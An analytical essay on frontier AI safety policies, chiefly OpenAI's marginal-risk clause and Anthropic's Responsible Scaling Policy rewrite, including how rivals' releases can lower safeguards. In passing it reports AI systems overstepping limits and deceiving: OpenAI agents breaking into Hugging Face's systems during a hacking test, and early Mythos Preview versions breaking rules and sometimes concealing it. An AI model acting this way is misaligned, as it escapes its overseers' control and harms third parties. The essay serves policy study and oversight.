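OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two capability thresholds for each area, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical could create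 a new kind of danger, and it needs safeguards even during development.

Version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, added a section on marginal risk that allows an exception. It applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical ability, without safeguards comparable to the ones OpenAI has committed to. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of ability, on three conditions:

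1. OpenAI judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

Suppose a rival releases a model that refuses almost nothing and can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. OpenAI could then relax the biology filters, but not the cybersecurity safeguards, on its own model with the same ability. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical models, but it only lets OpenAI lower the required safeguards, which must still be more protective than the rival's.

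OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the new version, describes a rival that releases a dangerous system, but the framework itself also covers a rival that only develops one. Attackers cannot use a model that its developer keeps private unless they steal it, so such a model is a poor reason to relax filters against misuse.

The first condition also does not define "meaningfully" or specify the date from which to measure the increase. The natural reading is that OpenAI would measure from the level of risk after the rival's release, since the clause describes that release as raising the baseline. That would make it a moving baseline, with no specified limit on the risk added at each step. The third condition requires little if the rival's safeguards are weak enough. For example, if OpenAI's filters stop 90% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 20%,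 OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stop only 25% and still satisfy the condition.

The thresholds are more stable because they use fixed baselines. In biology, OpenAI decides whether a model is High by how much it helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For AI research, the baseline is the productivity of OpenAI's researchers in 2024. A rival's release can therefore change what OpenAI has to do about a High model's danger, but not whether the model counts as High.

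OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, makes recommendations on safeguards. The company's leadership makes the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. No outsider has to agree that the conditions hold.

Rivals' models can also influence a decision less visibly. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". To assess this, it reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. This review is part of the ordinary procedure, and the framework does not require public acknowledgement of it. The group could therefore conclude that moderate safeguards are sufficient partly because a rival's are weak, without invoking the marginal-risk clause.

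### Whether the clause is in force and has been used

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has no exception for rivals' models. It requires OpenAI to withhold a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further measures bring the risk down, though it gives no figure for what is acceptable. OpenAI would still have to meet this requirement if it relaxed its safeguards under the older policy. The older policy remains in place, and OpenAI (2026) described it as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

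In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already under way. OpenAI still used the existing framework in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated Critical. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026) both defend that release by describing the model's own strengthened safeguards. Neither justifies it by citing rivals' models or the marginal-risk clause. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

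The clause therefore appears to remain in force until OpenAI finishes the rewrite. OpenAI has probably never used it, because the clause requires the company to acknowledge publicly that it has lowered its safeguards, and no such acknowledgement is known. Rivals' models may still have influenced the advisory group's ordinary judgements.

### How other companies word it

Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six companies' policies referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The policies differ in what a rival's model can change.

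| Company | Date of the wording | What other models can change | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | strength of safeguards in one area of ability | overall risk does not meaningfully increase |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | protection of a model's weights against theft | similar public models have weaker security |
| Meta | 2025 | whether a model counts as critical | the harm would not occur without this model |
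| Microsoft | February 2025 | whether a model has a dangerous ability, and at what level | what the model adds to available tools |
| Amazon | February 2025 | whether a model crosses a threshold | material help beyond existing tools |

Google DeepMind and Meta revised their policies in April 2026, so their rows show their earlier commitments, which may differ from their current rules.

In its February 2025 policy, Google DeepMind stated that its adoption of the safety measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The September version dropped that line but kept a milder form of the argument, that some measures have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them. It also allowed the company to adjust a model's protection against theft if the model was not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security. This is sensible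 when the public model is open-weight, since a thief gains little by stealing a model if anyone can download a similar one.

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) raises the security standard for misuse risks to include measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The commentary also criticises the policy for relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

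Microsoft and Amazon consider other models earlier, when they decide how dangerous a model is. Microsoft compares a model with available tools as part of assessing its risk level. A model rated high this year could therefore be rated lower next year, with no change in its abilities, because more help had become available elsewhere. Under OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology, the model would stay High. Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks require material help beyond "publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". The policy does not make clear whether a rival's chatbot counts as an existing tool. If it does, Amazon's threshold also rises as rivals release more capable chatbots.

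### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta's 2025 policy identified catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons, and described threat scenarios that could lead to them. It set its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario. A model reached the critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur "without this particular model". If Meta could not reduce the danger from a critical model, it would stop development, according to the policy text quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

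Suppose model A is the first that lets a small group make a certain weapon. The group could not succeed without A, so A counts as critical. Another company then finishes model B, which has the same ability. B does not count as critical, because the group could already succeed with A. Once both are available, A no longer counts as critical either, because the group could switch to B. The test then covers neither model, even though the group could not make the weapon without one of them.

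The test is whether one particular model is necessary for the harm, and it fails when either of two models would be sufficient. Courts in some jurisdictions reject similar reasoning when several companies contribute to the same injury. Meta's definition referred to the particular model, but Meta could have avoided the problem by asking whether the scenario required a model with this ability from any company.

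Model B might still have reached Meta's high or moderate thresholds, which depended on how much help a model gave. However, Meta weighed the benefits of release for models below the critical level, so the classification could affect whether Meta published the weights. Williams and colleagues add that it is unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduces Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework as a more rigorous version of the policy. The framework is still based on catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios, and now also covers loss of control.

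### The argument for loosening

Suppose 100 people a year try to use AI to plan a serious attack. A careful company's filters stop 90% of the attackers who try its model. A rival offers an equally capable model with no filters. If all 100 attackers know about the rival's model and can easily use it, they all get help whatever the careful company does, so its filters no longer prevent any attacks.

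The filters still have drawbacks. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on Astra could slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems. In August 2026, it estimated that monitoring its models during training and testing took about 20% as much computing power as the monitored work. Strict filters could even increase the risk if attackers have an unfiltered model while defenders face refusals and delays.

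Competition strengthens the argument for loosening safety rules, because customers who dislike the restrictions may move to the careless rival. More people would then use the less safe product, and the careful company would lose money and influence. Williams and colleagues note that no company gives this as a reason in its policy, and that strong safety standards can also win customers and attract staff. But OpenAI has since made a related point in public. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argued in late November that a developer who holds back alone can fall behind, and proposed rules for all developers.

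Biosecurity has some precedent for this reasoning. If several laboratories already work with a virus, regulators may judge that one more adds fairly little risk. But those laboratories work under strict outside supervision. An AI company that cites a rival's riskier release to justify loosening its own safety rules mostly judges for itself whether the comparison is correct.

### Three judgements about a rival's model

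Williams and colleagues divide the company's task into three judgements: whether the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, whether that model lacks equivalent safeguards, and whether total risk would stay about the same if the company lowered its own safeguards. A mistake in any of them could lead the company to lower its safeguards when it should not.

Companies struggle to assess even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. To assess a rival's model, a company may have to rely on press releases and published test scores, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated.

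OpenAI has treated its own models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, which leads to stronger safeguards. Making the same assumption about a rival's model would instead give OpenAI a reason to weaken its safeguards. OpenAI's clause guards against this by requiring the company to confirm the facts rigorously, provided that it sets a higher standard of proof for rivals' models than for its own.

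A rival's safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. A tester can see whether a model refuses a request, but the rival may also monitor accounts, ban users or limit certain abilities to vetted users, and it has good reason to keep some of these measures secret. Two companies may also achieve equal protection by different methods. Companies appear to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so comparisons with a rival's are even less reliable.

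Open-weight models are an exception to much of this. A company can download one, test it directly and see whether further training removes its refusals. OpenAI ran comparable tests on gpt-oss before releasing it. Companies also sometimes test one another's closed models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

To judge the total risk, a company has to decide how large an increase would be meaningful, which safeguards it could relax, and by how much. If it has an 80% chance of being right about each of these three questions, and the errors are independent, it has about a 51% chance (0.8³) of being right about all of them. The errors may also be biased in the same direction, because a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to see its rival's model as dangerous and poorly protected.

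### When misuse risk stays level

Even if a developer has perfect information about its rival, loosening its own safety rules leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's riskier model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, and an attacker may choose a famous model over an obscure one that would help more. Open-weight models can require powerful computers and technical skill, so someone used to a closed chatbot may find it hard to switch.

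Suppose that 30 of the 100 attackers in the earlier example do not know about the rival's model or cannot run it. They try the careful company's model, and its filters stop 27 of them. The other 70 get help from the rival's model, so 73 attackers get help in all. If the careful company removes its filters, all 100 get help. The filters are still useful, though they stop fewer attackers than they would if the rival had never released its model.

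The third condition is doubtful too. Williams and colleagues cite 2024 research that found that models judged safe individually can do more harm in combination. So even the 70 attackers who already have the rival's model might benefit if the careful company removed its filters.

These conditions make OpenAI's requirement of no meaningful increase in overall risk hard to meet if the company applies it strictly. OpenAI would need evidence about which models attackers know and use, as well as test results showing that the two models are equally capable.

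### Accidents and loss of control

Harm from accidents depends more on how many people use a badly protected model than on whether a dangerous model is available somewhere. The argument for loosening safety rules instead assumes that harm depends on availability. Suppose a chatbot without a certain safeguard gives seriously harmful medical advice to one user in 100,000. A rival with 10 million users would harm 100 people. If a company with 40 million users then dropped the same safeguard, it would harm another 400, and the rival's earlier release would not reduce that number. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about aviation, where it is hard to imagine a company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

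This objection applies less directly to OpenAI's clause than to the general practice, because the Preparedness Framework covers only very large harms in three areas and OpenAI handles most everyday accidents under other policies. But the framework does cover loss of control. The safeguards it can require for a High or Critical model include measures against the model causing harm without a malicious user.

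Measures that a developer uses to control its own AI systems remain useful even when a rival controls its systems poorly. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards it was then using in its public products would have prevented this. Those safeguards would have been just as useful if every rival had lacked them, because the danger came from OpenAI's own agents.

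More deployments also give systems more opportunities to affect one another. Williams and colleagues suggest that several uncontrolled models could exchange code and strategies and become harder to control than any of them alone. This is speculative, but it is another reason why a second unsafe system would still add risk when one already exists. Williams and colleagues also expect some broader social harms to grow with use, because each deployment can change the institutions and incentives around it.

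A rival's unprotected model can sometimes weaken the case for a misuse filter, but it has little bearing on whether a company should contain and monitor its own model. A more defensible clause would therefore treat these two kinds of safeguard separately. OpenAI's clause refers to the level of safeguards in an area of ability without making this distinction.

### A sudden fall or a gradual one

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which these clauses could lower standards across the industry. One is a "race to the bottom", in which one company abandons a safety norm and the others quickly follow to stay competitive. For example, if five developers each stop 90% of dangerous requests and one drops to 30%, the other four could drop to 31% within weeks and still be more protective than the first. OpenAI's third condition would limit how far each of them dropped, but the least responsible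 developer would in effect have set the standard for all five.

The other is a slower "boiling frog" process, in which small cuts accumulate and may go unnoticed. For example, one developer lets the share of dangerous requests it stops slip from 90% to 85%. The others drop to about the same level, each judging that its own change makes little difference to total risk. Later another developer slips by 5 points, and the rest adjust again. After ten rounds, they all stop only about 40% of dangerous requests, and roughly six times as many get through as at the start.

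OpenAI's conditions offer more protection against the sudden fall than the gradual one. The company would find it hard to claim that a cut from 90% to 31% had no meaningful effect, and it would have to announce the cut, which would give governments and the public a chance to respond. In the gradual case, each adjustment could pass the test and each announcement might attract little attention. A company could reduce this problem by comparing every adjustment with its safeguards on a fixed date, so that ten small cuts would count as one large one. It would still see only its own share of the increase in risk, and Williams and colleagues think the gradual path is especially plausible if no regulator or other body monitors the total.

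There is no public evidence that these clauses have started either process. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra, and Google DeepMind raised its security standard. But the conditions for OpenAI to use its clause are becoming more likely. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and the best open-weight models have been less than a year behind the closed frontier. An open model with similar abilities may already exist or appear soon, and its users could train away its refusals. OpenAI could test such a model to confirm this, which would settle the first two judgements and leave only the hardest, about the effect on total risk.

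## Anthropic's move from a fixed baseline to periodic reports

Until February 2026, Anthropic measured the weapons risk from its models against a fixed baseline, the technology of 2023. It promised to keep each model's risk acceptable largely regardless of what other developers did, though it too had an exception for careless rivals, in a footnote. It then dropped that promise and committed to publishing regular reports on the risk from all its models. The reports cover more than the old assessments did, but the new policy sets no level of risk at which Anthropic must stop.

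### The policy before 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a policy of this kind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Anthropic defined capability thresholds and, for each one, chose safeguards that it believed would reduce the absolute risk to an acceptable level, but it gave no figure for that level.

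It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels 2 and 3 (ASL-2 and ASL-3). Every model had the basic ASL-2 protections. ASL-3 added stronger defences against persistent misuse and against most groups that might try to steal a model, though not against states that target the company specifically. A model needed ASL-3 once it could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

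This weapons threshold used the fixed baseline, which was the online resources available in 2023. Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve with those resources to what they could achieve with full access to the new model. In both cases it assumed that they had funding and up to a year, but no specialist training. The comparison was meant to show how much risk the current generation of models was creating, though Anthropic conceded in a footnote that it was hard to make in practice.

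Anthropic used the 2023 baseline to decide when a model needed stronger safeguards, but it judged whether those safeguards were strong enough partly against a baseline that moved. To show that its ASL-3 protections worked, it needed evidence that attackers could rarely extract information that greatly increased their abilities "relative to other available tools". As other tools improve, the same leak adds less to what an attacker can do, so safeguards that fail this test one year might pass it the next.

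Anthropic did not fully assess every release. It required a new assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that converts better algorithms into the equivalent amount of extra training computation, or six months of improvements made after a model's initial training. (The interval had been three months until October 2024, when Anthropic lengthened it because the short deadlines led to hurried tests.)

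This rule handled small steps well because it compared each new model with the last one that had received a full assessment, so splitting a large advance into several releases would not have avoided the test. Suppose that after a full assessment, three models in a row each have 1.7 times the effective compute of the one before. The second then has 2.9 times the effective compute of the last assessed model and the third has 4.9 times, so the third needs a full assessment even though it is a modest step from the second.

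If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the threshold as crossed. If it then could not provide the required safeguards, or a temporary equivalent, it had to withdraw the model from use. If the missing safeguards were those against theft, it had to delete the model's weights and pause training any model as capable. Anthropic later gave up this commitment to pause.

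The exception for rivals applied if another developer had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, reasoning that this would add only a little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI's clause, the footnote did not require Anthropic to stay more protective than the rival.

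### The argument for dropping the commitment

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 and has revised it several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The company explains the rewrite as a response to a collective-action problem, in which no one can get a good result by acting alone. The total risk of catastrophe depends on several developers. If one pauses to improve its safeguards while others carry on without strong ones, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and to advance the public benefit. The world could end up less safe than if that developer had not paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

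The argument depends on the indirect effects of a pause. Suppose all developers together create a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe, and Anthropic's models account for 1 percentage point of it. If nothing else changed, a pause that removed Anthropic's share would lower the total to 4%. For the pause to make the world less safe, it would have to add more than 1 percentage point elsewhere, perhaps because users move to a less careful company or because safety research slows down. That is possible, especially if the pause is long. But the policy doesn't estimate this effect, and a company that would lose money by pausing has a reason to overestimate it.

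Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends to the whole industry. For known chemical and biological weapons, the plans and recommendations are similar. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and it expects to meet its recommendation that developers make a strong argument that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For AI that can automate AI research, the plans and recommendations differ more. Anthropic recommends that developers protect such models even against top-tier states and malicious insiders, but states that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

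Firm commitments to delay survive in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research:

1. Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

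That leaves out the situation the collective-action argument describes, in which several developers are close together and some are careless. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too, but it does not promise one.

The new policy also changes what happens when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's commitments stood unless it found that a rival was behaving recklessly. Under version 3.4, the commitments to delay apply only if it finds that its rivals are far behind or behaving well. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. In those cases, the old policy kept the safeguards in place, while the new one lets the company decide.

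Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal capacity. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from binding itself in advance. But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned all along that it might give up key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The footnote on rivals supports his account. But Anthropic could use the footnote only in response to a particular rival, and it would have had to acknowledge the danger when it did. The rewrite removed the general rule before the situation the rule was meant for had arisen.

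*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is cautiously favourable. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, and it values the new reports because they give the public more information. Its main criticisms are that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic discloses about itself, and that other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding adequate countermeasures. GovAI thinks the outcome depends on how Anthropic carries out the change and how other companies react.

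### What the Risk Reports cover

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers models used only within Anthropic that could pose a significantly greater risk than the models in an earlier report, either through automated research or through misalignment (acting against their developers' intentions). It always includes models that do large-scale research without human involvement.

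A rule that applies only to releases would miss such models. The August 2026 report covers an internal system called Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Anthropic's best public models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had decided not to release it. Model 2 could still cause harm inside Anthropic, for example by sabotaging research or influencing how the company trains later models.

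For each kind of danger, Anthropic must state the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It has also committed to acknowledging a significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small compared with that of other developers.

The reports describe the risk but don't limit it. Suppose Anthropic rates the risk as very low in one report, low in the next and moderate in the third. Each time, it could conclude that the benefits had grown too, and it might be right, since more capable models are usually more useful. Nothing in the policy would then require it to stop. The old promise to keep risk "acceptable" was vague, but it committed the company to holding a model back when its safeguards fell short.

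Normally the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by citing the risk from other AI systems, it must compare its models and safeguards with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trust is an external body that the company also consults about changes to the policy.

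This is a stronger check than OpenAI's clause because approval must come from outside the company's management. But Anthropic itself judges whether the comparison played a major role, and its definition of marginal risk analysis covers only arguments about the risk "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", which in context means other developers' systems. Anthropic can therefore justify a release by comparing the model with its own previous one without the board's approval, although a long series of such comparisons can hide a rising risk just as well.

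### Whether each analysis resets the comparison

Anthropic releases models more often than it publishes Risk Reports, so it needs a rule for models released between reports. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, required it to publish a discussion of any new public model that was "significantly more capable" than those in the latest Risk Report. Anthropic revised this rule in May, in version 3.3. Under the current version, 3.4, the requirement applies when the new model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public. An analysis in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, counts.

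To see the difference, suppose the last Risk Report covers a model that scores 100 on some scale of capability, and a lead of 15 points is significant. Anthropic then releases a model that scores 110, with a risk analysis in its system card, and later one that scores 120. Under the February wording, the last model is 20 points ahead of the Risk Report, so Anthropic must publish an analysis. Under the current wording it is only 10 points ahead of a model that Anthropic has already analysed, so no analysis is due. (The 15 points are invented, because neither version defines "significantly".)

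Each published analysis therefore resets the reference point for comparison. The old rule protected better against this because only a full assessment could move the reference point, whereas under the current rule a few pages in a system card can.

The consequences are limited, because the rule only determines when Anthropic must publish an extra analysis. A model that doesn't trigger the rule must still appear in the next Risk Report if it is publicly available by then. Anthropic has also assessed the risks of models that it considered no more capable than earlier ones. The reset could still hide an increase for a few months, which is a long time at the current pace of releases. Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 all came out between June and November 2026.

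A dispute about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, concerned another undefined term, "public release". The essay *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company missed a deadline under version 3.0. Anthropic had given the model to its launch partners before it extended access to 40 more organisations. According to the essay, any principled definition of public release that covered the second step would also cover the first, because the launch partners' products reach so much of the internet. The argument is reasonable, though a release to a few chosen partners is hardly public in the ordinary sense.

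### Ratings from Opus 4 to Fable 5.2

The table shows how Anthropic rated the risk of harmful autonomous action by its main models. This is the risk that a misaligned model, without any malicious user, sabotages work or takes other steps that make a later catastrophe more likely. The table leaves out smaller releases such as Opus 4.8 and includes the August Risk Report because that report changed the rating.

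| Model or report | Date | Compared with | Stated risk | Main reason or qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025; rated October 2025 | no earlier model | very low, not negligible | its abilities, behaviour and safeguards |
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Opus 4 | same as Opus 4 | met the conditions for coverage by Opus 4's report |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | threshold for automating a junior researcher | below the threshold | increasingly difficult to confirm |
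| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Opus 4.5 | very low, not negligible | separate report on sabotage and safeguards |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | earlier models | very low, but higher than before | earlier versions broke rules to finish hard tasks |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | previous assessment | very low | general access created new ways to cause harm |
| Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Mythos 5 and earlier Sonnets | very low, but higher than earlier Sonnets | less capable than the best models |
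| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Fable 5 | very low | not more capable overall, no new worrying behaviour |
| Risk Report | August 2026 | February report | low | recent cybersecurity incidents |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | earlier rating of very low | low | same level as the August report |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | previous alignment assessment | presented as a change from it | upgrade of the 5.1 models |

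The series began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the models in use in the summer of 2025 as practice for possible future obligations under the policy. The full report (Anthropic, 2025) also set conditions under which its conclusions would extend to later models, and Opus 4.1 met them. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, provided the conditions refer to Opus 4 itself and not to the last model that qualified.

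The rating stayed at very low from October 2025 to July 2026, though the risk changed. In April 2026, Anthropic said the risk was higher than for previous models. It had seen earlier versions of Mythos Preview take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks and, in rare cases, actively conceal what they were doing. Anthropic did not think this made significant harm much more likely. In June, it kept the rating for Fable 5 but noted that general access had opened new pathways to harm. It also rated the risk from Sonnet 5 that month as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

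A verbal rating can stay the same through many such increases. Suppose "very low" means a chance below 1 in 1,000. The risk could double three times, from 1 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000, and Anthropic could accurately call it very low each time. A fourth doubling would change the rating. Anthropic does not attach numbers to these ratings, so readers cannot tell how far each new model moved the risk within a rating's range. Reporting that a risk is "higher than before" helps, but readers cannot work out the total increase from a series of such statements.

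The assessment of Opus 5 shows how a rating can pass from one model to the next. Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 5 as very low because it had rated Fable 5 as very low, and it judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new concerning behaviour. The inference is fair if the rating of Fable 5 is right. But within weeks, Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk to low in the August Risk Report. That report covered Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with different safeguards. It did not cover Opus 5, which came out after the report's coverage date of 15 July.

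According to Axios, Anthropic raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The evidence came from what models had done, not from a new release scoring too high on a test. This shows an advantage of periodic reports, because a rule that only compared each new model with the last one would not have prompted Anthropic to reassess older models. The higher rating did not lead Anthropic to slow its development broadly. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, whose alignment risk it also rated as low.

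Even the absolute assessment relies partly on earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases its case on misalignment on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. One argument for the claim about hidden misalignment is that experience with previous Anthropic models makes it unlikely in the new ones. This experience is legitimate evidence if models change gradually, but the company lists as a limitation that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. It also lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

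The comparison with earlier assessments continued in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety documents, describes the alignment update for Fable 5.2 as a "delta", a change from the previous assessment. Such updates are quick to write and read, but a series of them doesn't show the total risk, so it matters how thoroughly the next Risk Report reassesses that total from scratch.

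### Automated research and tests that ran out of room

Anthropic's tests of automated AI research had a different problem because the models became too good for them. Version 2.2 set two thresholds. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It reached the higher one if it could produce two years of progress in one year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024. As an early warning, the company checked whether models could do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

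By early 2026 Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed the lower threshold. It concluded that Opus 4.6 had not, but described the judgement as more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had prepared for this when it launched Opus 4.5, by planning to write a sabotage report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. These would be the kind of report that the policy required above the threshold, but Anthropic would write them whether or not the model had crossed it. It published the Opus 4.6 report on that basis. This was a cautious response to uncertainty, and it shifted the focus from whether a model had crossed the threshold to how much risk the model posed.

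In the February Risk Report, Anthropic then used a survey of how people used the model as part of its case on automated research. By August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests were saturated, meaning models scored so well that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence.

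The overall speed of AI progress has increasingly taken the place of the tests. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if progress becomes twice as fast and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Twice as fast means that a year brings as much progress as two years would have before, so if effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

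Anthropic compares this with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI. The baseline is a good one because gains that AI has already produced do not raise it. But in July the company clarified that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if it were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. It reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace would not indicate.

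A test of how fast models are improving cannot detect an accumulated rise in capability. Suppose models improve by 10 points a year, and a score 50 points above today's would be dangerous. They would reach that score in five years, and every model along the way would be exactly on trend. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June, one reassuring finding was that the model was on the expected trendline. Another was that it remained well below the company's human engineers in ability, which is more useful here because it concerns the model's level of ability. METR also tested the model and obtained results consistent with this conclusion.

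The first part of the new threshold does set a level, so the rise could not continue unnoticed for ever, but that level is much higher than the old lower threshold. A model could automate the work of every entry-level researcher and still fall well short of replacing the whole research staff.

### Biological weapons and a corrected rating

Testing against the weapons threshold gave a clearer result in 2025, when Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The *System card* for Opus 4 describes trials of how much the model helped people with the steps towards acquiring a biological weapon, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from it, and tests on virology and on evading the screening of DNA orders.

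In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

The definition of that second ability still uses the fixed baseline. To judge whether a team would otherwise need a scarce expert, Anthropic suggests in a footnote to version 3.4 comparing against, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The 2023 comparison still helps determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, but crossing one no longer commits Anthropic to stop if it cannot provide the safeguards it recommends.

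The rating of the weapons risk also rose, because of a gap in Anthropic's safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off for eleven months on platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the gap covered 133 million chats. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the risk in the real world, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also concluded that other undiscovered problems of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

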